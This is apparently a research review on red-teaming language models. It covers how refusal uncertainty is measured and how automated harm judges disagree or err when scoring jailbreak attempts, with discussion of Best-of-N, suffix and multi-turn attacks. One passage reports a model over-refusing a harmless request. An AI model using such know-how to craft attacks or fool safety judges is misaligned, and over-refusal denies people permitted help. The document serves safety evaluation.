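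In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues add up the probabilities of a longer list of refusal openings. This catches more refusals, but some entries are the beginnings of others, so the total can count the same response twice. Any list will also miss some refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined the refusals that a detector of this kind had missed. Of those, 37% opened by deflecting the request, 26% by pushing back on it, and 25% with an explicit refusal in wording that wasn't on the list. Another 4.3% started to comply and refused later, and adding those openings to the list wouldn't help because ordinary answers start the same way.

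*Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes an alternative in which developers train the model to begin every refusal with a special token, then read that token's probability directly. This avoids the problem of wording, but the training changes the target that the red team is supposed to be testing.

### Asking the target

A team can also ask the target whether it would refuse. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) had four models predict how they would respond to 300 requests and rate their confidence from 1 to 5, then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted correctly 95.7% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.017. Llama 3.1 405B was correct 80.0% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.216, mostly because it predicted refusals that didn't happen.

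Sonnet's low calibration error is a poor guide to its uncertain cases, because the average is mostly over requests that it treated consistently. On requests that it refused in some wordings and answered in others, its accuracy fell to about 78%. GPT-5.2's accuracy on such requests was between 66% and 69%. GPT-5.2 also made 80% of its errors at the highest confidence level, so selecting its low-confidence predictions would have missed most of those errors.

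Gondil found at most one request per model with a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and concluded that real ambivalence is rare. The design can't support that conclusion, because each refusal rate comes from one response to the original request and one to each of two paraphrases, not from repeated samples of one wording. With three responses, the rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the range from 40% to 60% is bound to be almost empty.

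Self-prediction may also be less accurate for other kinds of refusal. *RefusalBench* (2025) tested whether models decline to answer when the documents they receive don't support an answer. Calibration errors on refusals ranged from 0.226 to 0.519, and the models gave more than 73% of all predictions maximum confidence.

In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between "comply" and "refuse" and measured the probability of each option, instead of asking for a stated confidence. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5, an older model that takes both images and text. It refused more often when choosing an option than when responding to the request. Across a range of defences, the refusal rates from the two methods had a rank correlation of only 0.59. The researchers warn that they haven't validated the option probabilities as real refusal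 probabilities.

### Distance from a boundary

If a team has access to the target's weights, it can look at the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as the model reads a prompt. Subtracting the average activations for answered prompts from the average for refused ones gives a refusal direction. The more closely a new prompt's activations align with that direction, the more likely the model is to refuse.

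*Question, Then Affirm* (2026) tested this on 324 prompts in 108 matched sets. At later layers, a refusal direction learned from one part of the data predicted refusals in the rest with an AUROC above 0.95. That is much higher than the 0.764 for "I can't", but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and prompts differ.

Epifantsev and colleagues compared alignment with the refusal rate itself, which is closer to what a red team needs. In Llama-3.1-8B, alignment was lowest for open questions that the model never refused, higher for those it refused one to five times in ten, and highest for those it refused at least six times. The last group had a cosine similarity of about 0.11 to the refusal direction, compared with 0.03 for benign prompts and 0.34 for a reference set of harmful ones. In Qwen3-8B, the same pattern was weak and noisy.

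Strong alignment with the refusal direction means that the target will probably refuse, so the target is most uncertain about prompts with middling scores. The direction alone doesn't show where the boundary lies. As with refusal openings, a team needs some rollouts to find the score at which refusal and compliance are about equally common. It would have to repeat them whenever retraining changes the target.

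### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, called a trace, before its response. Two rollouts can differ because they follow different traces or because the same trace leads to different responses. Suppose a target produces five traces for a prompt, two of which always lead to compliance and three to refusal. Then c is 0.4 and the overall spread is 0.24, but the spread among responses that follow the same trace is zero. A second target might comply 40% of the time after every trace. Its overall spread is also 0.24, and fixing the trace doesn't reduce it.

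*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) separated the two sources by generating five traces for each of 2,446 prompts and five responses after each trace. A judge scored each response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full and convincing compliance. The table gives the average standard deviation of those scores, first over all of a prompt's responses and then over responses that share a trace.

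| Model | All responses to a prompt | Responses after one trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop would appear even if the traces had no influence. If a prompt drew 24 refusals and, by chance, one compliant response, the standard deviation over all 25 would be about 0.20. Within traces, it would be 0.4 for one trace and zero for the other four, an average of 0.08. The halving in the two DeepSeek models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but chance can hardly explain the near-disappearance in GPT-OSS-20B.

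For more direct evidence, Yamaguchi and colleagues also picked prompts on which the trace seemed to decide the outcome and sampled ten new responses after each trace. In the examples they list, almost every trace led to either ten refusals or ten compliant responses. The first sentence of the trace often determined the outcome in the Llama-based DeepSeek model, while in GPT-OSS-20B the outcome was determined more gradually.

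When the trace decides the outcome, 25 responses from five traces contain only about five independent observations, so a team measuring a reasoning model's refusal uncertainty should generate a new trace for every rollout. If the team reads a refusal score from the model's activations, the same rollout can look like a firm refusal or a likely compliance, depending on where the team takes the reading. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in some reasoning models with poor safety results, such a score stayed high during the reasoning and dropped sharply at the last few tokens.

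### Three hard cases

Even a perfect measurement of refusal uncertainty doesn't show what the uncertainty is about. The table compares four hypothetical prompts. Any response that isn't a refusal counts as compliance.

| Request and behaviour | c | c(1 − c) | Harmful rate p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused half the time and otherwise answered in full | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Harmless, refused half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
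| Harmful, refused half the time and otherwise answered uselessly | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Harmful, always answered in full | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Some harmless requests have a high spread. One of the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues list asks for a social media post arguing for a ban on surrogacy, a common position in public debate. GPT-OSS-20B wrote the post after two of its five traces and refused after the other three, which gives a spread of 0.24. A selection rule based on refusal uncertainty would rank this prompt near the top, though an expert would probably find nothing harmful in any of the responses. The prompt exposes over-refusal, which later training could correct, but a team that mistook the prompt for an attack and trained the target to refuse it would make the problem worse.

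The target's activations don't reliably separate harmless requests that sound harmful from harmful ones. Lu and colleagues sorted 250 such harmless prompts and 300 harmful ones into two clusters by their activations. Even at the best layer, the clusters matched the true labels less than 76% of the time. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) also found that harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse overlap with malicious prompts in the models' internal representations. A prompt's position near the refusal boundary is therefore weak evidence that it is harmful.

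The way useless answers to harmful requests are scored affects the measured refusal uncertainty. Long and colleagues searched for refusal phrases and counted every response without one as compliance. Yamaguchi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it gave the user no specific help. For the third prompt in the table, the first method gives a spread of 0.25 and the second gives zero. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* also used a judge that counts responses as refusals if they are irrelevant or only repeat the request.

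Whether useless answers count as refusals can affect conclusions about safety. In Larsen's study, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, where it made up 3.0% of responses. Larsen suspects that the models were less coherent at that temperature, so the low rate may not be a safety improvement. Treating useless answers as refusals brings c closer to the harmful rate, but it also hides the fact that the target didn't refuse. That could matter a great deal if a more capable successor doesn't refuse either.

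A harmful request that the target always answers is the most serious of these failures, yet its refusal uncertainty is zero, the same as for a harmful request that the target always refuses. Selecting prompts with high refusal uncertainty would therefore exclude both. Llama-3.2-3B answered 37.3% of the harmful prompts in Habibi and colleagues' dataset. They sampled one response per prompt, so it is unknown how many of those prompts the model would answer every time, but ranking by refusal uncertainty would put any such prompts last.

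Larsen found that in all four models, prompts with higher compliance rates tended to be less stable, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70. This doesn't show that refusal uncertainty tracks failure in general, because these models refused between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time. When most prompts have a c well below 0.5, the spread rises with c almost automatically. Above 0.5 it falls again, so a weaker target or a stronger set of attacks could reverse the correlation.

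A low spread doesn't mean that a prompt is safe, either. If the target complies with a harmful request only 5% of the time, the spread is about 0.05, but someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The spread is also symmetrical, so it doesn't distinguish a target that usually complies from one that usually refuses. A harmful request that the target answers 10% of the time has the same spread, 0.09, as one it answers 90% of the time, although the second produces nine times as many failures.

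## How the two uncertainties get mixed together

A red team that samples many responses to one prompt and judges each one gets a list of verdicts, some "harmful" and some "harmless". The verdicts can vary because the target gave different responses, because the judges disagreed about the same response, or both. If the team reduces the list to one number, such as the share of "harmful" verdicts, it can no longer tell what caused the variation.

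### Splitting the variance

Let a(y) be the average verdict on one response y, taken over several judges or several runs of one judge, and let v̄ be the average of all the verdicts on the prompt. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, then gives:

v̄(1 − v̄) = variance of a(y) across responses + average of a(y)(1 − a(y))

The left side is the total variance of the verdicts, which takes this form because every verdict is 0 or 1. The variance across responses is large when the target gives some responses that the judges call harmful and others that they call harmless. The average of a(y)(1 − a(y)) is large when the judges give conflicting verdicts on the same response.

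Suppose a target refuses half the time and complies half the time. The judges call 90% of the compliant responses harmful and, by mistake, 10% of the refusals. Their errors are spread evenly across responses, so a(y) is 0.9 for every compliant response and 0.1 for every refusal. The total variance is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from differences between responses and 0.09 from disagreement among the judges about the same response. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) also uses the law of total variance, to separate differences between test questions from variation in a model's repeated answers to one question.

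An error that all the judges share doesn't show up as disagreement. If every judge flags every refusal to a prompt, all the verdicts are 1, both terms are zero, and the prompt looks like a certain failure. If they all flag only the refusals that repeat the request, the error adds to the variance across responses, as if the target were sometimes harmful. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about scores, that a bias common to the whole panel becomes part of the average.

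Which source of variance is larger depends on the setting. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the same 80 conversational questions ten times each and score one another's answers from 1 to 10. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the variance from repeated answers was 0.27 and the variance from differences between judges was 0.95. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were zero and 0.43. These scores measure quality, but if harm verdicts behave similarly, much of the apparent uncertainty of a strong target could come from its judges. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), also outside safety, the variance from resampling responses was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from judging, with a fixed group of judges whose combined verdict was fairly stable.

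For safety verdicts, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes 73% of the variance to differences between judges and their interactions with items and instructions. That figure describes the average score on a benchmark, though, and the study used only one response per model and prompt, so it can't show how much a target's responses vary when someone repeats a prompt.

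### MultiBreak's single score

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, combine both kinds of variation in one selection rule. They built a benchmark of 10,389 multi-turn attacks by repeatedly generating candidates, testing them, and fine-tuning the generators on the ones that worked. According to their implementation details, four open models respond to each candidate, and two language-model judges, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini, assess each response, giving eight verdicts per candidate. Filters remove refusals and candidates that drifted too far from the original request.

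The rule sorts what remains by the average of the eight verdicts and their standard deviation:

- accept the candidate if the average is at least 0.75
- send it to another model for rewriting if the average is below 0.75 and the standard deviation is at least 0.2
- discard it otherwise

For verdicts of 0 and 1, the standard deviation equals √(v̄(1 − v̄)), so although it is meant to identify borderline candidates, it adds no information beyond the average, v̄. With eight verdicts, the rule discards a candidate with no harmful verdicts, rewrites one with between one and five, and accepts one with six or more. A single harmful verdict gives a standard deviation of 0.33, so any threshold above zero and up to 0.33 would produce the same decisions. Song and colleagues say their method is insensitive to the exact thresholds, which must be true of this threshold within that range.

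One mistaken verdict is therefore enough to make a candidate look promising. If all four responses are harmless and each judge independently flags 5% of harmless responses, there is a 34% chance that at least one of the eight verdicts will be "harmful". The rule can also underrate a strong attack. If all four responses are harmful and one judge misses three of them, the candidate gets only five harmful verdicts, and the rule sends it for rewriting.

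*MultiBreak* gives two explanations of the score. The main text describes a high score as a sign that an attack works on some models but not others, a chart presents the score as the judges' uncertainty, and the appendix mentions both. The chart shows the score falling after rewriting in each round. The judges may have agreed more, but the score is a standard deviation, so it also falls whenever the average verdict moves away from 0.5. With eight verdicts, it falls from 0.50 to 0.33 whether the number of harmful verdicts goes from four to seven or from four to one.

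Neither the paper nor its appendix compares the rule with a version that skips the rewriting step or chooses candidates for rewriting at random. The generators' success rates rose over the early rounds, but the generators were also training on a growing set of accepted attacks, so the rise doesn't show that the uncertainty score helped.

### Four targets and two judges

The table shows two invented candidates that pass MultiBreak's filters. Each pair of numbers shows judge 1's and judge 2's verdicts on one target's response.

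| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target A | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Target B | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Target C | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Target D | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Average verdict | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance across responses | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average disagreement about a response | 0.25 | 0 |

The rule sends both candidates for rewriting. For candidate 1, the judges disagree about every response, and nothing suggests that the targets differ. An expert should read some of the responses to find out which judge is right, because rewriting the attack won't settle that. For candidate 2, the judges agree that the attack works on A and B and fails on C and D. Rewriting makes sense if the aim is an attack that works on every model, but a team that only wants to repair target A already has the failure it needs.

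Judges can disagree almost as much as they do about candidate 1. When Song and colleagues tested the finished benchmark on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Llama Guard counted 83.3% of the attacks as successful and GPT-4o-mini counted 26.6%. If both judged the same responses, they disagreed on at least 56.7% of them. In a human check of responses from that model, Llama Guard matched people's labels 77.2% of the time and a GPT judge only 13.4%. On responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the GPT judge matched people's labels more often than Llama Guard did (88.6% against 77.9%), so always trusting the same judge wouldn't solve the problem.

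Candidate 2 doesn't show that any single target is uncertain. If A and B always comply and C and D always refuse, all four have a refusal uncertainty of zero. MultiBreak's usual procedure can't measure one model's uncertainty, because it sets the targets' temperature to 0 while building the dataset and takes the spread across models. In a smaller experiment with GPT-OSS-20B as the only target, Song and colleagues instead estimated uncertainty from five repeated attempts at each harmful request. That comes closer to refusal uncertainty, but pooling two judges' verdicts would still mix in the judges' disagreement.

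A team that already has verdicts like these can compute the two variances separately without collecting more. With only two judges, however, this separation is only approximate. If both judges gave verdicts at random, they would sometimes agree by chance, and half of the total variance would appear to come from differences between responses. With ten random verdicts per response, that share would fall to a tenth.

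### One harmful verdict in 64 rollouts

The two uncertainties can't be separated when each response gets only one verdict. Each a(y) is then 0 or 1, so the measured disagreement is zero and all the judge's noise counts as variation in the target.

Suppose a target never fails on a prompt, and a team samples 64 rollouts and judges each one once. The judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, independently each time. The chance of at least one harmful verdict is:

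1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47

Now suppose the judge is perfect and the target fails 1% of the time. The chance of at least one harmful verdict is again 47%. The number of harmful verdicts has the same distribution in both cases, with a 34% chance of exactly one and an 11% chance of exactly two, so no statistic based on that number can distinguish the cases.

More generally, if p is the true harmful rate, s is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and f is the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags, then:

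apparent harmful rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With s = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the apparent rate is 5% for a prompt that never fails and 90% for one that always fails. The target's true spread is zero in both cases, but the apparent spreads are about 0.05 and 0.09. Judge errors can therefore make a perfectly consistent target look uncertain.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) both describe a correction that solves this equation for p:

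p = (apparent harmful rate − f) / (s − f)

If the apparent rate is 1%, the corrected estimate of p is 0 for a judge with f = 0.01 and 0.01 for a perfect judge. The correction needs error rates measured against trusted labels. It suits a whole dataset better than a single prompt, because a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses overall may wrongly flag 20% of the safe responses to one unusual prompt.

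Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, sampled 64 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 adversarial prompts and labelled each response by a majority vote of three guard models. A prompt was eligible for training if some but not all of its responses were labelled harmful, so that it had both a failure to learn from and a safe response to imitate. A single safe response that the panel mislabelled as harmful could therefore make a prompt eligible.

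Gupta and colleagues found 2,388 eligible prompts. A target that never failed, judged by a panel with a 1% false-positive rate, would produce about 2,370. But if those errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, only about 20 prompts would have four or more harmful verdicts, and the study found roughly 1,500. Either the target really failed on many of these prompts, or the panel's errors were concentrated on particular ones.

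The prompts with a single harmful verdict are more doubtful. There were about 466 of them, and 2,607 prompts with none. If the panel's errors were independent and equally likely on every prompt, that ratio would imply a false-positive rate of at most about 0.3%. Even at that rate, about one in six prompts that the target always handled safely would get at least one harmful verdict and become eligible.

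Requiring more harmful verdicts doesn't separate the causes either. The hardest half of the eligible prompts had a harmful rate of at least 9.4%, or six harmful verdicts out of 64. Independent errors at a 1% rate would produce that many in fewer than one in 20,000 prompts, so the cut-off removes nearly all noise of this kind, along with nearly all prompts on which the target really does fail 1% of the time.

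### Checking the positives

Separating the two causes takes new information about the responses, such as another run of the judge, a verdict from a different judge, or a human label. Only the responses already flagged as harmful need checking. In a set-up like Gupta and colleagues', with 320,000 rollouts, a 1% flag rate would leave 3,200 to check.

If the judge flags a safe response through a random 1% error, running the judge again on that response will flag it only 1% of the time. Any change in the verdict must come from the judge, as with byte-identical responses. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested repeated judging with four automated attacks, five targets and two sizes of Llama Guard 3. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature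 was set to 0.

Monteuuis and colleagues treat the drop as a correction of inflated results, but some of the lost successes may have been real. A judge that correctly flags a harmful response 95% of the time will flag it in all ten of ten runs only 60% of the time. Requiring only a majority of the runs to flag it would lose far fewer real successes. At temperature 0, however, a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Gupta and colleagues used that setting for their guards, so reruns would have revealed little.

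A second judge can catch errors that the first makes every time. If each judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and their errors are independent, both will flag the same safe response only once in 10,000. Over 64 safe rollouts, the chance of at least one false positive falls from 47% with one judge to 0.6% when both must agree. But judges with similar training may make the same errors, and a second judge can also reject real failures. Swapping one judge for another can also change the apparent uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate in *The Instability of Safety* was 27.3% with one judge and 32% with another.

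Human review is the most direct check. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people graded 400 responses that an automated judge had rated harmful. When the judge had flagged only one of a prompt's sampled responses, it was right 54% of the time. For attacks tested with a single response at temperature 0, it was right 59% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Accepting every lone positive would therefore have added nearly as many false failures as real ones, and discarding them all would have lost many real failures.

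Several positives on one prompt are stronger evidence than one. If each has a 54% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 79% with two positives and 90% with three. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) therefore recommends collecting several positives instead of stopping at the first. But the errors may not be independent, because something in the prompt may mislead the judge into flagging one safe response after another. A person who reads two or three of those responses will probably notice the mistake.

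## Whether judge uncertainty points to real failures

A team that has isolated its judges' uncertainty still has to decide whether to label the uncertain responses. Two studies from 2026 seem to support opposite answers. In one, the judges split on about a tenth of the responses, which included most of the real failures. In the other, the judges did little better than guessing, even when they agreed. Much of the conflict comes from differences between the response pools. One was full of refusals, while the other contained only responses that an automated judge had already flagged.

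### Eight judges on 1,040 responses

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) sent 520 harmful requests to each of two models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using an attack that adds an optimised string of text to each request. They ran eight judges on the 1,040 responses: a search for refusal phrases, three classifiers (Llama Guard 3, the HarmBench classifier and OpenAI's moderation service), and GPT-4o with four different sets of judging instructions. One author labelled every response without seeing the judges' verdicts and counted 48 successful attacks, or 4.6%.

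All eight judges rejected 918 responses, and all eight accepted 10. They split on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes. If a team had used "the judges split" as its selection rule, the precision (the share of selected responses that are real failures) and the recall (the share of all real failures that the rule selects) would have been:

precision = 39 / 112 ≈ 35%

recall = 39 / 48 ≈ 81%

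A random 112 responses would have contained about five successes, so selecting the splits multiplied the yield by 7.5.

The other nine successes must have received unanimous verdicts. Llama Guard 3 missed three successes in total, so at most three of the 918 unanimous rejections were mistakes. Between six and nine of the ten unanimous acceptances were therefore real successes, and at least one was a false alarm.

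Random selection is a weak baseline, though. Wan and colleagues report each judge's misses and false alarms, so we can calculate how well selecting the examples that judge flagged would have worked.

| Responses selected | Number to read | Successes found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 112 | about 5 | 5% | 11% |
| Judges split | 112 | 39 | 35% | 81% |
| At least one judge flags | 122 | 45 to 48 | 37% to 39% | 94% to 100% |
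| Refusal-phrase search flags | 68 | 41 | 60% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 flags | 65 | 45 | 69% | 94% |
| GPT-4o flags, yes-or-no verdict with stated criteria | 47 | 39 | 83% | 81% |
| OpenAI's moderation service flags | 58 | 13 | 22% | 27% |

The best GPT-4o judge found as many successes as reading the responses the judges split on, with less than half the reading. Even the crude search for refusal phrases did better than disagreement. But a team needs human labels to tell which judges are good, and it doesn't have them when it chooses. A team that relied on the moderation service would have found only 13 successes. Using several judges protects against choosing a bad one, and reading every response that at least one judge flags protects better than reading only the splits, though it means reading ten more responses.

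A poor judge also causes disagreement. The moderation service flagged 34 of Llama-3's responses that were not successes according to the human labels. The phrase search classified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. So at least 32 of the 112 splits arose because the moderation service flagged an apparent refusal.

Other disagreements arose because the judges defined harm differently. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates. Llama Guard 3 and the moderation service flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. The moderation service has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were responses to misinformation requests.

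The 35% is uncertain. With 112 responses, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 27% to 44%, and one person assigned all the labels, using a criterion they wrote after a pilot. A response to a weapons request counted as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even if those steps wouldn't fully work, but fake news had to be plausibly harmful. The targets date from 2023 and 2024 and resisted about 95% of the attacks, so the numbers may not carry over to newer models whose failures are harder to recognise.

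### Two judges on four million responses

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) includes a human audit of a far larger raw pool, four million responses from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to slightly altered harmful requests. Two judges, Granite Guardian and the HarmBench classifier, scored every response. The researchers labelled 500 responses by hand, drawn from groups with different combinations of verdicts, and left out 37 they were unsure about. The last column gives each group's size multiplied by the share of its sample they labelled harmful.

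| Verdicts | Responses | Harmful share of the labelled sample | Implied harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 5,092 | 88% | 4,500 |
| Only HarmBench flags | 6,118 | 73% | 4,400 |
| Only Granite flags | 169,052 | 2% on the 20 hardest prompts, 12% on the rest | 20,400 |
| Neither flags | 3,819,738 | 3% | 119,000 |

The two judges disagreed about 175,170 responses, of which about 14% were harmful, nearly four times the 3.7% rate in the whole pool. But these responses included only about 17% of all the harmful ones (the recall), because most of the harm was in the much larger group that neither judge flagged. The estimated rate of harm in that group is based on 3 harmful responses among 96, with a 95% interval from 1% to 9%. If the rate were 1%, recall would rise to about 37%, still less than half of the 81% in Wan and colleagues' pool.

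Ranking by entropy also treats every split between two judges the same, since each has the maximum entropy of one bit, whichever judge flagged the example. But the audit found that the splits differ in accuracy. HarmBench, which is stricter about what counts as harm, was right 73% of the time when it alone flagged an example, compared with at most 12% for Granite. A team can estimate this difference by labeling a small sample from each kind of split, then use it to decide which splits to label next.

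### A pool that a judge had filtered

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges under much harder conditions. The researchers attacked four open models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests and five methods. The simplest method repeated the plain request. Best-of-N used the most samples. It made up to 10,000 attempts with small random changes to the text, then selected the response that a judge rated most likely to be harmful. People labelled only the responses that StrongREJECT, a judge trained to score jailbreaks, scored above 0.5. The researchers explain that labelling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals.

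The paper gives the total number of labels as 6,642 in its abstract and 6,442 in its introduction. The breakdown matches the first figure, since the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and collected 4,272 more labels through the annotation platform Labelbox. The paper also describes the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the pool and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages appear to be swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The distribution of ratings also shows that the harmless share can't be 22%. People rated responses from 1 (least harmful) to 5, with 1 and 2 counting as harmless, and the paper reports fewer responses at each step up the scale, so the two lowest ratings must cover at least 40% of the pool.

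On these figures, nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong. The human standard was not especially strict, since it counted a response as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. For the main comparison, they cut the pool to 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for every pairing of attack and target, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper reports an average accuracy over all requests of 57% in one place and 53% in another. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

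Moving the threshold didn't make the judges reliable. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. At 0.48, a harmful response was slightly less likely than a harmless one to get the higher score, so neither the top nor the middle of the ranking was a good place to look for failures.

The judges' agreement did not reliably predict their accuracy. The researchers measured agreement as one minus the entropy of the four judges' vote, averaged it over all the responses to each request, and compared it with the judges' average accuracy on that request. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong, so a team can't substitute unanimity for labels. Because the comparison uses averages for whole requests, it doesn't test whether, within the same request, judges are more likely to misjudge a response that splits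 them than one they agree on unanimously.

The judges also made many of the same mistakes. The researchers released a dataset, JudgeStressTest, of 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges was right. If these came from the same balanced set of 2,746, they made up 35% of it, while four independent judges that were each right 55% of the time would produce about 24%. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, three of the judges were right only 17% to 30% of the time, compared with 51% to 59% overall. Over-flagging could explain part of this, since judges that flag almost everything in a pool will all be wrong about the same harmless responses.

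Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli had nine language models judge whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had each labeled. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Harm verdicts may be more or less correlated than this, but JudgeStressTest's results suggest that the problem is at least as serious for suspected jailbreaks.

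*A Coin Flip for Safety* also offers ReliableBench, a set of 41 requests that are easier to judge, on which judges averaged 70% accuracy. The paper introduces it as a set with strong agreement between judges, but the researchers chose the requests by ranking them on the judges' accuracy against human labels. ReliableBench therefore doesn't show that a team could find the easy cases from agreement alone.

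### Why the pool changes the answer

Both studies used the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, so a difference in judges can't be the whole explanation. In Wan and colleagues' pool, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the successes and only 2% of the other responses.

Bayes' theorem shows how much a split should change a team's estimate. Let D mean that the judges split on a response. Odds are the probability that a response is harmful divided by the probability that it isn't, and a split changes them as follows:

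odds of harm after a split = odds of harm in the pool × P(D | harmful) / P(D | harmless)

In Wan and colleagues' pool, the judges split on 39 of 48 harmful responses (81%) and 73 of 992 harmless ones (7.4%), so they were about 11 times as likely to split on a harmful response. When the judges split, the odds of harm rise from 0.048 (48/992) to 0.53 (39/73), which means that 35% of the responses they split on were harmful.

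Suppose the same rates applied to the pool of 100,000 responses from the start of the report, of which 3% are harmful. The judges would split on about 9,600 responses, and about 25% of those would be harmful. Using the 500 labels on a random sample of the split responses would uncover about 127 failures, compared with 15 for a random sample of the whole pool.

The ratio is so high because most of the harmless responses are refusals, and judges rarely disagree about those. Imagine that 95% of the harmless responses are plain refusals, on which the judges split 3% of the time. The other 5% are near misses, such as jokes and empty promises, on which they split 90% of the time. Then:

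P(D | harmless) = 0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.90 ≈ 0.074

These invented rates reproduce the observed figure. If a filter removes the refusals, the only harmless responses left are the near misses, and P(D | harmless) rises to 0.90. The ratio falls to 0.81/0.90, or 0.9, so a split is now weak evidence against harm.

The same thing happens in Wan and colleagues' real data if Llama Guard 3 acts as the filter, as StrongREJECT did in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Llama Guard 3 flagged 65 responses, of which 45 (69%) were successful attacks. At least one other judge rejected 55 of the 65, and between 36 and 39 of those 55 (65% to 71%) were successful. A team could therefore learn almost nothing about whether an attack had worked from another judge's disagreement with Llama Guard 3, even though the responses, judges and labels were the same as before.

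Judges can still do better than guessing when a dataset contains no refusals. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two human-labelled datasets, one of which had no refusals. Of the 330 GPT-4o mini responses in that dataset, 73 (22%) were successful jailbreaks, almost the same share as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The best judge, JADES, which breaks a request into parts and scores each one, was right 95.2% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge, one of the weaker ones, was right 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were successful jailbreaks. Calling every response harmless would have been right 78% of the time.

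A filter based on a judge's verdict is stricter than one that only removes refusals. If a harmless response passes it, one automated judge has already misclassified that response, and judges with similar training are likely to make the same mistake. That probably explains much of the gap, but the studies also differ in other ways. Mu used a recent language model for five of the six judges, and the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often produced distorted text that is rare in judges' training data.

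Newer judges also often disagree about filtered pools. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports verdicts from five frontier models from different companies on 6,840 attempts that an automated judge had already flagged. GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% as harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%, so the panel must have split on at least 46.5% of the attempts, or about 3,180. In Wan and colleagues' raw pool, eight older judges split on 11%. Selecting the split attempts from the filtered pool would still leave about half of it to read. The four judges other than Gemini agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of the attempts, but judges share errors, so this doesn't prove that Gemini was wrong.

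### High scores and uncertain scores

A good judge gives most real failures a high score, so the uncertain middle can be a poor place to look for them.

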